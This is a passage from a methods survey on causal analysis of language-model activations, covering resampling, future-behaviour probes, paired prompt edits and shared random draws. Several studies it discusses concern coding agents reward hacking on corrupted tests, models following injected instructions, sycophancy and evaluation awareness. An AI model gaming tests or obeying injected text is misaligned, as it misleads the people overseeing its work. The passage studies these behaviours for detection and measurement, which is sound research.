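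A simple case shows how strong this effect is. The choice depends on whether the average noise of a pool of 100 neurons is above or below zero, and everything follows a normal distribution. If a neuron's noise has correlation $\xi$ with that average, its choice probability is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\xi/\sqrt2)$. A "bystander" here is a neuron outside the pool whose noise is as correlated with each pool member's as theirs are with each other.

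| Correlation between any two neurons | Neuron in the pool | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.650 | 0.637 |

A neuron that plays no part in the decision looks almost as important as the neurons that make it, even if its correlation with them is only 0.1. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* describes how this can happen when one neuron receives a signal and passes it to neighbours wired to it.

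The decision may also affect the neurons. Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, showed monkeys randomly varying images and measured how much the images affected the choice at each moment. If neurons carry the stimulus's influence to the decision, their correlation with the choice should be strongest when that influence is strongest. An abstract on the work, *Predicting perceptual decisions from the activity of individual sensory neurons*, reports that the stimulus's influence instead fell over the trial while the neurons' correlation with the choice grew.

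In *Decision-related feedback in visual cortex lacks spatial selectivity*, Quinn, Seillier and colleagues (2021) trained two monkeys to judge one pattern and ignore another on the opposite side of the screen. The ignored pattern had almost no effect on the monkeys' choices. Yet neurons in area V2 that responded to it had an average choice probability of 0.53, compared with 0.55 when the pattern they responded to was the relevant one. Shared noise was an unlikely explanation, because when the monkeys weren't doing the task, neurons on the two sides of the brain lacked the pattern of correlations it would require.

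*Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* (Zhao, Yates and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from recordings of many neurons at once. The direction in activity space that carried the stimulus had a choice probability of 0.546, while the remaining directions together had 0.591. The choice signal rose late in the trial, which fits feedback better than the other possible explanation, that the brain reads its own neurons inefficiently.

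### Repeating exactly the same stimulus

Two clouds of dots generated with no overall direction can still differ, because the computer usually draws new random dots for every trial. One cloud may by chance drift slightly to the left, which affects both the neurons and the choice. Pooling several prompts of similar difficulty creates the same problem. Wimmer and colleagues compared ordinary trials with trials that repeated one exact sequence of dots.

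| Part of the trial | New dots each time | Same dots repeated |
|---|---|---|
| First second | 0.532 | 0.512 |
| Second second | 0.529 | 0.533 |

Early in the trial, repeating the same dots lowered choice probability to 0.512, with a standard error of 0.008, which may be no better than chance. Much of the early signal had therefore come from differences between stimuli. In the second half, repetition made no clear difference, as would be expected if the signal came from feedback from a forming decision. The evidence is moderate, because only 41 neurons had repeated trials and the early difference was about twice its standard error.

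A stronger test is to silence the neurons. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, did this with a drug near their recording electrodes. They recorded local field potentials, slower electrical signals that partly reflect input from elsewhere and so survive the drug. In the 30–70 Hz band, choice probability was 0.526 before silencing and 0.521 after. Silenced neurons can't influence a choice, so this signal must be linked to the choice in some other way. In the 70–150 Hz band, choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501. Hou and colleagues consider this drop consistent with a causal role, but silencing would also abolish a feedback signal that showed up only in local firing.

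Sensory neurons probably influence decisions and are also influenced by them. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports an early, steady signal in V2 and a feedback-like one in V1, in the same monkey. Lange and Haefner (2022), in *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference*, call the balance between the two directions largely an open question. Macke and Nienborg, in *Choice signals in sensory cortex*, draw several causal diagrams that would all produce the same correlation between neural activity and choice, including one that involves the previous trial. A researcher can't determine which diagram is right from the correlation alone, however many trials they record.

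### Where the comparison with brains fails

Neurons are noisy, so two trials with the same stimulus can differ inside the brain before the animal decides, and this noise can affect the choice. A language model's units have no comparable noise, apart from rounding, so a feature that differs within a block is always a consequence of sampled text. It may also affect what comes next, if later computation uses it.

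The bystander problem is also worse in a language model. Noise is weakly correlated between monkey neurons, but when sampling has produced only two different texts, all the features that differ between them are perfectly correlated.

A researcher studying a language model knows exactly when a random choice was made and with what probabilities. Feedback is also easier to trace than in a monkey's brain, where it runs through connections that the experimenter can't see. Information in a transformer moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, so a decision that forms in a high layer can reach a lower layer only after the model has written a token that depends on it. Anyone can read that text, so a researcher can measure a feature before the text reveals the decision.

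### Probes trained before and after the answer

Kortukov and colleagues applied this distinction to reasoning models. In their terms, a detection feature responds to behaviour already in the text, and a prediction feature indicates what the model will do later. Standard steering vectors usually come from comparing finished responses that show a behaviour with finished responses that don't, so they rely on detection features.

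The researchers recorded the middle-layer activation at the end of each sentence and trained a linear probe to predict from it the share of continuations resampled from that point that showed the behaviour. For each behaviour, they trained on 100 prompts and tested on 100 others. Across 24 combinations of model and behaviour, the probe's accuracy at predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not ranged from 64% to 91%, and it exceeded 70% in 20 of them. Its estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for free-form behaviours such as refusal, and by 20 to 30 points for multiple-choice questions.

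Some of the errors come from the labels. If the true probability is 60% and a researcher samples ten continuations, the observed share will be 50% or lower about 37% of the time, so even a perfect probe would often appear to be wrong. Accuracy can also make a probe look better than it is when a behaviour is rare. One model, gpt-oss-20b, chose the wealth-seeking answer in only 7.7% of ordinary runs, so always predicting "unlikely" would be accurate most of the time. The size of the error is a better measure, and the probe's errors were smaller than those of a constant guess in every combination.

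Kortukov and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour is already visible. For every behaviour, this detection probe was worse than the earlier probe at predicting outcomes from the reasoning. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and roughly disappeared on the final answers. The researchers conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently.

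This conclusion is plausible, but position could explain part of the gap. The detection probe was not trained on activations from the middle of a chain of reasoning, which differ from those in an answer for many reasons unrelated to the decision. If these differences raised all its scores by the same amount, its accuracy would fall even though it still ranked the responses correctly. Comparing AUROCs at one position at a time would avoid this problem.

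The prediction probe might also have learned mostly about prompts, like the published maths probe that Bulut reconstructed. The baselines were a random guess and the dataset average, neither of which uses the prompt. A probe that had learned only that some requests usually lead to compliance would beat both. In another experiment in the same paper, however, the probe has to distinguish continuations of a single prefix.

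### Choosing sentences by their probe score

The experiment uses a method called Future Probe Controlled Generation. The model samples ten candidates for its next sentence. The software runs each one through the model, applies a probe to the resulting activations and keeps the sentence with the highest predicted probability of the behaviour, or the lowest. It repeats this until the response is complete. Nothing edits the activations. These were the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

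| Behaviour | Lowest score kept | No selection | Highest score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with a harmful request | 29.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| Following an injected instruction | 28.2% | 61.6% | 82.1% |
| Preferring a small immediate reward | 5.1% | 46.2% | 88.9% |
| Siding with a user who is in the wrong | 13.8% | 69.7% | 93.9% |

The rates moved in the intended direction for all four models and all six behaviours, though one shift was only 1.4 points. A few rates are less reliable because the researchers excluded responses that didn't follow the required format. In the last row of the table, they excluded 8% of the responses with the lowest scores and 15% of those with the highest.

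All the candidates at one step share a prefix. If the probe detected only information about the prompt, its ranking of the candidates would be unrelated to the outcome, and selecting by that ranking would have no effect. The shifts are therefore good evidence that the probe detects real differences within blocks.

It is tempting to conclude that the probe's feature drives the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test that. Let $q(c)$ be the probability of the behaviour after candidate $c$, and $f(c)$ its probe score. If the software selects once between two independent candidates and the model then continues normally, the rate changes by

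$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q(c_1)-q(c_2))\,\operatorname{sign}(f(c_1)-f(c_2))\big]$$

The change depends only on how likely each text is, what happens after it, and how the score ranks it, not on whether or how the network uses the feature.

In the earlier example, the reply begins with "Sure", "Sorry" or "First" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model then complies in 80%, 10% and 35% of cases. A probe scores "Sure" highest and "Sorry" lowest. If we sample two candidates and keep the one with the higher score, the reply begins with "Sure" 75% of the time, "First" 16% and "Sorry" 9%, and compliance rises from 50% to 66.5%. Compliance would rise by the same amount if the rest of the network ignored the feature, or if we replaced the probe with a written list of the three words in the same order.

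Selection therefore measures the causal effect of choosing text by its feature value. This effect is useful for controlling a model, but it is an effect of the text rather than of the feature itself.

Selection keeps each step close to the model's ordinary behaviour, whereas an added vector can push activations into states that no prompt produces. Keeping the best of ten sampled sentences makes any given sentence at most ten times as likely as usual. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text, rose in one of twelve tests of selection on the DeepSeek model and in nine of twelve tests of activation steering. But the limit multiplies with each sentence, reaching $10^{20}$ over 20 sentences, so selection can produce a whole response that the model would almost never write unaided.

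### Comparing moments within one run

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, October 2026) handles variation between tasks in another way, by comparing different parts of the same response. The study used 103 runs in which the model Qwen3.5-27B worked on programming tasks with corrupted tests that no honest solution could pass. In 42 runs the agent cheated, for instance by writing special answers for the faulty tests. A language model labelled sentences in which the agent expressed an intention to hack and sentences in which it declined to, for example by accepting that the tests would fail.

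For each run $r$ in the training set, Meek and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all other sentences, $\mu_r(\text{other})$, from that of the hacking sentences, $\mu_r(\text{hack})$. They then averaged over the set $R_h$ of training runs with at least one hacking sentence:

$$v_h = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{r \in R_h}\big[\mu_r(\text{hack}) - \mu_r(\text{other})\big]$$

They built a declining vector $v_d$ in the same way, scaled both vectors to length one, and subtracted $v_d$ from the first vector to get a hacking direction $u$.

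Subtracting within a run removes everything that stays constant during it, such as the task. But this compares moments rather than random draws, and hacking sentences don't occur at random moments. Both hacking and declining sentences tend to come late in a stretch of reasoning, shortly before the agent edits a file or runs a command. The hacking and declining vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 (0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction), although they should represent opposite decisions.

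Meek and colleagues suspected that the shared part reflected an upcoming action. To test this, they took stretches of reasoning with no hacking or declining sentences and compared tokens 20 to 60 places before the next action with tokens more than 200 places before it. They matched the two groups on how long the agent had already been reasoning, so the comparison wouldn't just measure elapsed time. The resulting direction separated the two groups in new runs with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for a probe that had learned only position. Its cosine similarity with the shared part was 0.63.

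Subtracting the declining vector didn't remove this component completely. The hacking direction still had a similarity of −0.24 with the approach to action, because declining usually means submitting the work and stopping. Pushing activations away from hacking therefore also pushes them towards finishing. If a researcher saw less hacking after such a push, they couldn't immediately tell whether the move away from hacking or the move towards finishing had caused it.

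The direction also comes from sentences whose wording already expresses the hack, so it begins as a detection feature. To test whether it gives advance warning, Meek and colleagues tracked it over the reasoning before the first edit that implemented a hack. The highest value in a short window predicted such an edit better than the average did, which suggests brief spikes rather than a steady rise. That warning may be enough for a monitor that only has to stop the edit. But agents often write out a plan before acting on it, so a spike before the edit may still come after the written decision.

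A researcher could find out by stopping runs shortly before the first hacking sentence and sampling many continuations from there. The dataset has only one run per task, and a full run takes about three hours on a powerful GPU. Continuations that stop at the next edit would take much less time.

### Predictions made before any reasoning

Some decisions can be predicted from a model's activations before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two small reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a search function, or respond without one. Probes trained on activations from just before the first reasoning token predicted this choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, predicted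 final answers from activations at the last token before the reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks.

Features measured at the end of the prompt can't be records of written reasoning, since none exists yet, but they vary only between prompts. If a prompt leads to a tool call in 60% of runs, the activations at its end may encode that rate but not which runs will make the call, because the random draws that decide this haven't happened. The within-block AUROC, which compares runs of the same prompt, is therefore exactly 0.5.

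The high scores therefore show how strongly the prompts determine whether the model calls a tool. Suppose a probe could read each prompt's exact probability of a tool call. If these probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe's AUROC would be only 0.83. If half the prompts had a probability of 5% and half 95%, it would be 0.95. Scores above 0.9 suggest that for most of these prompts, sampling had little effect on the outcome. Such prompts make poor branch points, and an early probe could help a researcher skip them.

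The scores also don't show that the feature leads to the decision. About 57% of prompts in the main tool benchmark call for a tool, while others make requests that the available tools can't answer. A probe may detect whether the request matches the tools, and that match would affect the decision whether or not the model uses the feature the probe found. Both teams also changed many decisions by steering, which is separate evidence.

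Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the decision became less predictable about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was almost perfectly predictable by the end. They suggest that reasoning introduces some uncertainty. The wording of early reasoning may also vary more, which would make the decision harder for a linear probe to find. Resampling at both points would show whether the outcome probability itself had changed.

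### Choosing the measurement window

A researcher looking for features that might lead to a decision should measure from the first token where continuations differ and stop before the text states the choice. What counts as stating the choice depends on the task. For a coding agent, the sentence that announces the hack states the choice, and it may come long before the edit.

The end of the window shouldn't depend on the runs under study. A researcher can sample a separate pilot batch from the same prefix and mark where each response first reveals its choice. If the earliest such point is token 42, the researcher can stop at token 35 in every continuation of the main batch. Because all the runs share this cut-off, it can't reveal which outcome a run had. Some branch points have no usable window, because an opening such as "Sorry" reveals a refusal immediately. Openings such as "Okay, so I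 need to" and "Alright, so I need to" leave room to measure activations before the choice appears.

Several checks can show whether the window is early enough and what the feature is responding to:

- **Is the outcome still open?** Sample about 20 new continuations from the end of the window in a few runs. If nearly all of them end the same way as the original run, the decision was settled earlier, even if the text didn't state it.
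- **Can a reader already tell?** Give a person or a language model the text up to each position and compare its within-block AUROC with the feature's. A feature that rises only after the reader can predict the outcome is probably a record. An earlier rise is weaker evidence, because the feature may simply respond to the token at the fork.
- **Is an action approaching?** Compare the feature at points equally far from the next action in runs with different outcomes, or check it against a direction like the one Meek and colleagues built.
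- **Do the words alone raise it?** Insert a sentence that states the choice into runs that were heading the other way. If the feature becomes as high as in runs that made the choice unprompted, it responds to the statement, whatever led to it. It may still influence the tokens that follow, so this check can identify a record but can't rule out that the feature is also a cause.

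## Comparing near-identical prompts

All continuations of a prefix share the same activations at its end, so repeated sampling can't show whether a feature at that point matters. A small edit to the prompt can change those activations before the model samples any tokens. For example, a researcher might ask a question with and without a remark about a professor's opinion, then compare both the answers and the activations at the end of each prompt.

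Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the two prompts have identical activations, apart from rounding, at every position before the first token that differs. Any effect of the edit must pass through that token or later ones, which narrows the search for it. Comparing the activations before that token is also a simple way to check the recording software.

Prompts that ask for the same thing can produce different activations. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares requesting a task through written instructions with requesting it through worked examples. It identifies attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose output describes the task when translated into words. Different prompts for the same task activated these heads to different degrees, which helped explain why the model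 did better on some prompts than on others.

Keeping the rest of the prompt fixed removes confounding from the surrounding text, but not from whatever else the edit itself changes.

### One edit, several treatments

Changing "he" to "she" in a medical case changes the patient's gender, but also which words appear, how well they fit the surrounding text, and perhaps the number of tokens. Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that every such edit is a compound treatment. The effect of "gender" is well defined only if all ways of expressing the change have the same effect, but a model may respond differently to new pronouns than to a line that states the patient's sex.

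They therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that should not change the answer. On 919 medical exam questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence.

Yang and colleagues also revisited an earlier study that had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. The models read 100 patient descriptions and answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The researchers edited the descriptions by swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language or adding expressive language. For each edited description, they made a paraphrase that changed about the same share of tokens. They used five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only five tests were significant after correction for multiple testing,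 all for expressive language on the smaller model.

Matching the size of the edit turned out to be important. On the question of whether patients could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from changing 5% of tokens to changing 60%. Rerunning the original prompt isn't an adequate baseline either. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 didn't show significantly more than paraphrasing did. (Labelbox's test with altered terminal output included a rewording baseline for the same reason.)

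The method can detect a large effect. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. But 100 descriptions and a strict correction leave little power to detect modest effects, and paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning make those effects even harder to detect. The results show that gender edits were hard to distinguish from rewording, but they don't show that gender had no effect.

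Comparing how many answers change can also miss a consistent direction. Suppose gender swaps and paraphrases each change 14% of answers. The paraphrases change answers equally often in each direction, but the gender swaps only change them from "see a doctor" to "stay at home". The gender swaps therefore raise the share of "stay at home" answers by 14 percentage points, while the paraphrases leave it unchanged.

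Yang and colleagues used a signed measure on 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Rewriting a biography as a woman's lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of answering "professor" by about 0.5. The effect was clear, but gender swaps changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The model was usually so confident that a shift of 0.5 didn't change its answer.

Prompts that differ in several ways at once can also mislead probes. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model distinguishes tests from real use, usually by comparing benchmark questions with ordinary chat requests, which also differ in format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote chat requests in the format of benchmark questions, and a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B labelled 94.5% of them as tests. When the training data included both contexts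 in both formats, this error rate fell to 7.2%.

That improvement may be partly illusory. The real-use prompts in both formats came from one collection of chat requests, while the test prompts came from other datasets. Devbunova evaluated the new probe on held-out prompts from the same sources, so a probe that had learned to recognise that collection instead of the context would still score well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a tighter design, building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents one task as a test and as real use, with matching style, length and topic. This controls for format, but the probe could still be responding to words such as "benchmark".

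### Building a fair comparison

A researcher who wants to separate a property from its wording can proceed as follows:

1. Write several versions of each contrast. For gender, one version might change the name, another the pronouns and another an explicit statement. An effect that appears in only one version probably depends on that wording.
2. Write several rewordings that keep the meaning and change about as many tokens as the contrast does.
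3. Match length and token positions. Replacing a one-token name with a three-token name moves everything after it by two positions. If the lengths can't match, compare activations at landmarks such as the last token of the prompt.
4. Sample many continuations of every version.
5. Calculate one difference for each pair of prompts, and base the statistics on those differences.

If a language model makes the edits, it may also correct grammar or change the tone. *RATE* (2024), which studies models that score responses, deals with this by rewriting each text twice. For example, the first rewrite makes a positive review negative, and the second makes it positive again. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of comparing one with the original, cancels any side effects they share.

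The last step in the list is necessary because an edit can have different effects in different prompts, and more seeds don't reduce that variation. Suppose there are $K$ pairs of prompts with $n$ continuations of each version, the outcome has probability $p$, and the edit's true effect varies between pairs with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the average effect is then about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{2p(1-p)}{Kn}$$

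For $p = 0.5$ and effects that typically vary by 10 percentage points between pairs, this gives the following standard errors, in percentage points. The last column shows the standard errors from wrongly treating all continuations as independent.

| Prompt pairs | Continuations per version | Correct standard error | Naive standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
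| 40 | 25 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

With ten prompt pairs, sampling ten times as many continuations barely helps, and the naive calculation makes the result look far more precise than it is. Spreading the original number of continuations over 40 pairs works better.

Whether prompts or repeated sampling account for more variation depends on the outcome measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to prompts and 11% to repeated sampling. For the number of ideas, the figures are 4% and 34%. A small pilot can show which source of variation is larger for a given outcome.

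### Omitted properties

Bundled edits are a case of omitted-variable bias, which occurs when an analysis leaves out something that differs between the groups and affects the outcome. Suppose an edit shifts each unwanted property $k$ by $\delta_k$, and a one-unit shift in that property changes the outcome by $\gamma_k$. If the effects simply add up and the property of interest has effect $\tau$, then

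$$\text{observed difference} = \tau + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\delta_k$$

Suppose replacing a man's name with a woman's raises the interview rate by 6 points, but the new name also suggests an older candidate, which by itself adds 4 points. Gender then accounts for the other 2. Using many names helps if some suggest older candidates and others younger ones, because the differences average out, but it won't remove the bias if all the women's names suggest someone older.

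Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, develop this idea for texts with human readers. Texts that contain factual errors may also contain inflammatory language, so the "natural" effect of errors includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies them. The "isolated" effect is the difference in readers' responses to texts with and without errors when the rest of the language follows the same distribution in both groups.

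Nobody can measure all the rest of the language, so a researcher has to approximate it, for instance with an embedding, a vector that summarises a text. Lin and colleagues give a limit on the bias from what this approximation omits:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the squared error in predicting the outcome. The overlap measure $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight in the estimate, and it becomes large if the approximation nearly determines whether the property is present. The researcher chooses $C_Y$ and $C_D$, which express how much the omitted language could add to predictions of the outcome and to the weights, respectively.

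A more detailed summary of the text can make the estimate more fragile. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.10 and a crude summary gives no information about whether the property is present. If the property occurs in half the texts, $\nu^2$ is 4. With $\sigma^2 = 0.20$, the estimate keeps its sign as long as $C_Y C_D$ is below $0.10/\sqrt{0.20\times4} \approx 0.11$. A richer summary might lower $\sigma^2$ to 0.15 but also predict the property with 95% certainty, which raises $\nu^2$ to $1/(0.95\times0.05) \approx 21$ and lowers the threshold to about 0.06. The lower threshold may still be acceptable because the richer summary omits less.

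Paired edits avoid the overlap problem for the surrounding text, because the same text appears with both versions. They can still fail to account for differences within the edit, such as the age a candidate's name suggests.

### Pairs made from natural sentences

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) is an early use of paired edits to study activations. The researchers took Spanish sentences from existing collections and changed the grammatical gender or number of one noun. For example, "el programador talentoso" (the talented male programmer) became "la programadora talentosa". A program used each sentence's structure to find the article and adjective that had to change with the noun.

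Without pairs, a researcher would average the activations of masculine nouns in some sentences and feminine nouns in others. The difference would include everything else that varies between those sentences, such as the jobs and topics they mention. With pairs, each sentence supplies its own comparison. If $h$ is the noun's activation vector and $s_i$ is the rest of sentence $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(\text{masculine}, s_i) - h(\text{feminine}, s_i)\big]$$

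In a version of BERT, paired estimates from different collections pointed in similar directions. They agreed less well with the unpaired estimates, and poorly with estimates from sentences built from templates. Template sentences are easy to control, but they evidently don't represent ordinary text well.

The pairs also exposed a weakness in ordinary probes. A probe predicted gender from the representation of a whole sentence with over 90% accuracy, but accuracy fell to around 60%, not far above chance, once Amini and colleagues added the edited sentences to the data. The probe had apparently relied on context that usually goes with one gender, which edited sentences such as "The man gave birth to 6 babies" pair with the other.

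A native speaker checked 100 of the edits and judged 73 to be accurate, so roughly a quarter of the pairs may have differed in unintended ways. Adding the average difference to a word's representation brought another model's predictions much closer to its predictions for the edited sentence. The paired average worked slightly better than the unpaired one for gender, but slightly worse for number.

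Experiments that compare near-identical prompts mostly estimate how a property of the text affects activations. To learn whether those activations affect behaviour, a researcher needs a further step, such as using the prompt change as an instrumental variable.

### How a hint or a name reaches the answer

Much of a prompt edit's effect may come through the reasoning the model writes. Macar and colleagues examined this with the 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's supposed opinion had swayed the model. They used the chains of reasoning that never mentioned the professor.

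Macar and colleagues cut each chain of thought after every sentence, placed the text up to the cut after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the professor's answer more often as they included more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual. Across all the original responses, the token "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, was 30% less common when the hint was present. They conclude that the hint biases many small decisions during the reasoning, and they call the result "nudged reasoning".

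The transplants show that the biased text is enough to produce the answer after the hint is removed. The gradual rise in the answer's likelihood is weaker evidence about the hint, because the researchers chose chains that ended in the professor's answer. Any such chain must eventually make that answer likely, even if the model wrote it without a hint. Transplanting unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise is due to this selection.

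Randomly chosen hinted chains would be better for measuring how much of the hint's effect comes through the reasoning. Suppose the model gives the professor's answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. If it gives that answer 44% of the time when given the unhinted prompt and a complete chain from a random hinted run, the reasoning text accounts for 24 of the 30 percentage points.

For the résumé test, Macar and colleagues sampled 500 responses for each name on each of eight résumés, then resampled once from every sentence. They replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, grouped the sentences by meaning, and estimated how much each group changed the chance of an interview. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified were among the common sentences that strongly reduced that chance.

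They then compared stereotypically Black female names with stereotypically White male ones. Kinds of sentence that favoured an interview were somewhat more common in responses for the Black female names. Across kinds of sentence, the correlation between effect on the interview decision and difference in frequency between the two groups was 0.25, so the effects account for only about 6% of the variation in those differences.

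A separate regression produced the study's most striking figure. It predicted each decision from the name and from which of 16 kinds of sentence appeared in the response. On average, the sentences mediated 77.5% of the name's effect, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. If $c$ is the name's effect before the regression includes the sentences and $c'$ is what remains afterwards, the mediated share is

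$$1 - \frac{c'}{c}$$

An effect of 10 points that shrinks to 2.25 would give 77.5%.

Reading this causally requires assuming that nothing else affects both the sentences and the decision. The researchers assigned the names but not the sentences. Suppose an early remark makes the model more likely to reject a candidate and also to write "this person may not fit the role" later on. The later sentence predicts rejection and can absorb part of the name's effect in the regression, even if removing that sentence would not change the decision. In an example from Macar and colleagues, "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a 99% rejection rate but has almost no causal effect, because earlier text has already determined the answer.

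The regression also assumes that a sentence has the same effect whichever name is in the prompt, and that all that matters about a kind of sentence is whether it appears. The ratio becomes unstable when the name's total effect is small. The researchers got better estimates for individual kinds of sentence by resampling, but they didn't use resampling to calculate the 77.5% figure. They could test the figure by transplanting reasoning between prompts with different names, as they did between hinted and unhinted questions.

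### Forecasts with one article removed

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues looked for the effects of prompt edits in the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events from news articles. They removed one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In another 489 comparisons, they inserted one misleading article. Each time, they measured the change in the model's stated probability and in the output of a probe trained to predict whether the model's forecast was correct.

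The sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.565 over all 1,792 cases, where 1 would mean the same order. The probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 83.6% of the time. For the removed articles, the researchers also measured how much the written reasoning changed, which had a rank correlation of only 0.215 with the change in the forecast. In 107 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 points but changed the reasoning no more than ordinary resampling did. The probe still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these cases.

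Sarfati and colleagues used some good controls. They reran the unedited prompts through the same software, averaged three responses per prompt in the removal experiment, and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole questions, so they didn't treat edits to one question as independent. But they didn't compare the edits with meaning-preserving rewrites. The 84% figure also needs comparison with the score from always guessing the more common direction, which could be well above 50% if removing articles usually lowers confidence.

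"Unchanged" reasoning is also a loose description, because the researchers measured it by overlap in words and characters. A single changed word, such as "unlikely", can reverse an argument without reducing the overlap much.

The study gives reasonable evidence that the probe can help audit a forecaster. It doesn't show that the forecast depends on the feature the probe measures, because the edited article can affect both. The researchers trained their probes on activations from the written reasoning, so shifts in the probe's output may partly reflect text the model sampled after the edit.

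### Using the same random draws for both prompts

Some of the difference between two responses to near-identical prompts is sampling luck. A researcher can reduce it by giving both prompts the same noise, a method known in simulation as common random numbers. If $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the outcomes under the two prompts, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_1-Y_0)=\operatorname{Var}(Y_1)+\operatorname{Var}(Y_0)-2\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0)$$

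When each outcome has probability 0.5, each has variance 0.25, so with independent draws the difference between them has variance 0.5. If shared draws make the outcomes correlate at 0.6, their covariance is $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$, and the variance of the difference falls to $0.5 - 2 \times 0.15 = 0.2$. The researcher needs only 40% as many pairs of runs for the same precision. The average difference stays the same because each prompt still produces its usual distribution of responses.

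*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied shared noise to different models answering the same questions. This reduced the number of samples needed by 40% in one comparison and by up to 75% for very similar models. For very different models, the outcomes were almost uncorrelated and the benefit disappeared.

The method fails in the same way when responses diverge. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The new story repeated the search for a legendary island almost word for word, but it ended in a reunion with a lost love instead of a sad ending about treasure. After the first different token, the same noise applies to different sentences, so a draw that selected a sad turn in the first story may select an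 adjective in the second.

As a rough calculation, suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being where two paired responses first differ, and that their outcomes are unrelated after that. Then 61% of pairs still match after 500 tokens, but only 14% after 2,000. If the outcome is decided at the end of the response, these percentages are also the correlations between paired outcomes. The variance in the earlier example would then fall from 0.5 to about 0.2 for 500-token responses, but only to 0.43 for 2,000-token responses.

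*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured a similar decline after small changes to a model's weights instead of its prompt. With shared seeds, the correlation between the original and altered models' scores on school maths problems was 0.88 for the smallest change and 0.28 for a change ten times larger.

Shared draws also make activations easier to compare. As long as both responses contain the same tokens, their positions line up, and any difference between their activations comes from the prompt edit. A researcher can extend this comparison by feeding one fixed response through the model after each prompt, but that response may be less natural under one prompt than under the other.

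Both prompts in a pair should use the same random seed, and different pairs should use different seeds. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that using one seed for a whole set of multiple-choice questions made the answers correlated. A draw that favoured the letter B on one question favoured it on others too. Twelve sets of runs with a separate seed for each answer showed no detectable pattern of this kind.

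A matched pair of runs cannot by itself show what a particular response would have been under the other prompt, because the answer depends on how the software turns noise into tokens, as it does for questions about a single incident. Chatzi and colleagues use Gumbel-max sampling partly because it tends to keep the original token unless the edit makes another relatively more likely.

Suppose a model replies with a single token and complies with a request 40% of the time under one prompt and 50% under another. The table shows how many runs would change, depending on how the random draws for the two prompts are related.

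| Draws for the two prompts | Refusal becomes compliance | Compliance becomes refusal | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, with Gumbel-max sampling | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Independent | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| As opposed as possible | 50% | 40% | 90% |

In every row, the edit raises compliance by 10 percentage points. The share of responses that it "changed" ranges from 10% to 90%, because that share also depends on how the draws are paired. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the results of judging which of two responses is better can depend on the pairing too. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that shared noise could change the ranking of several models.

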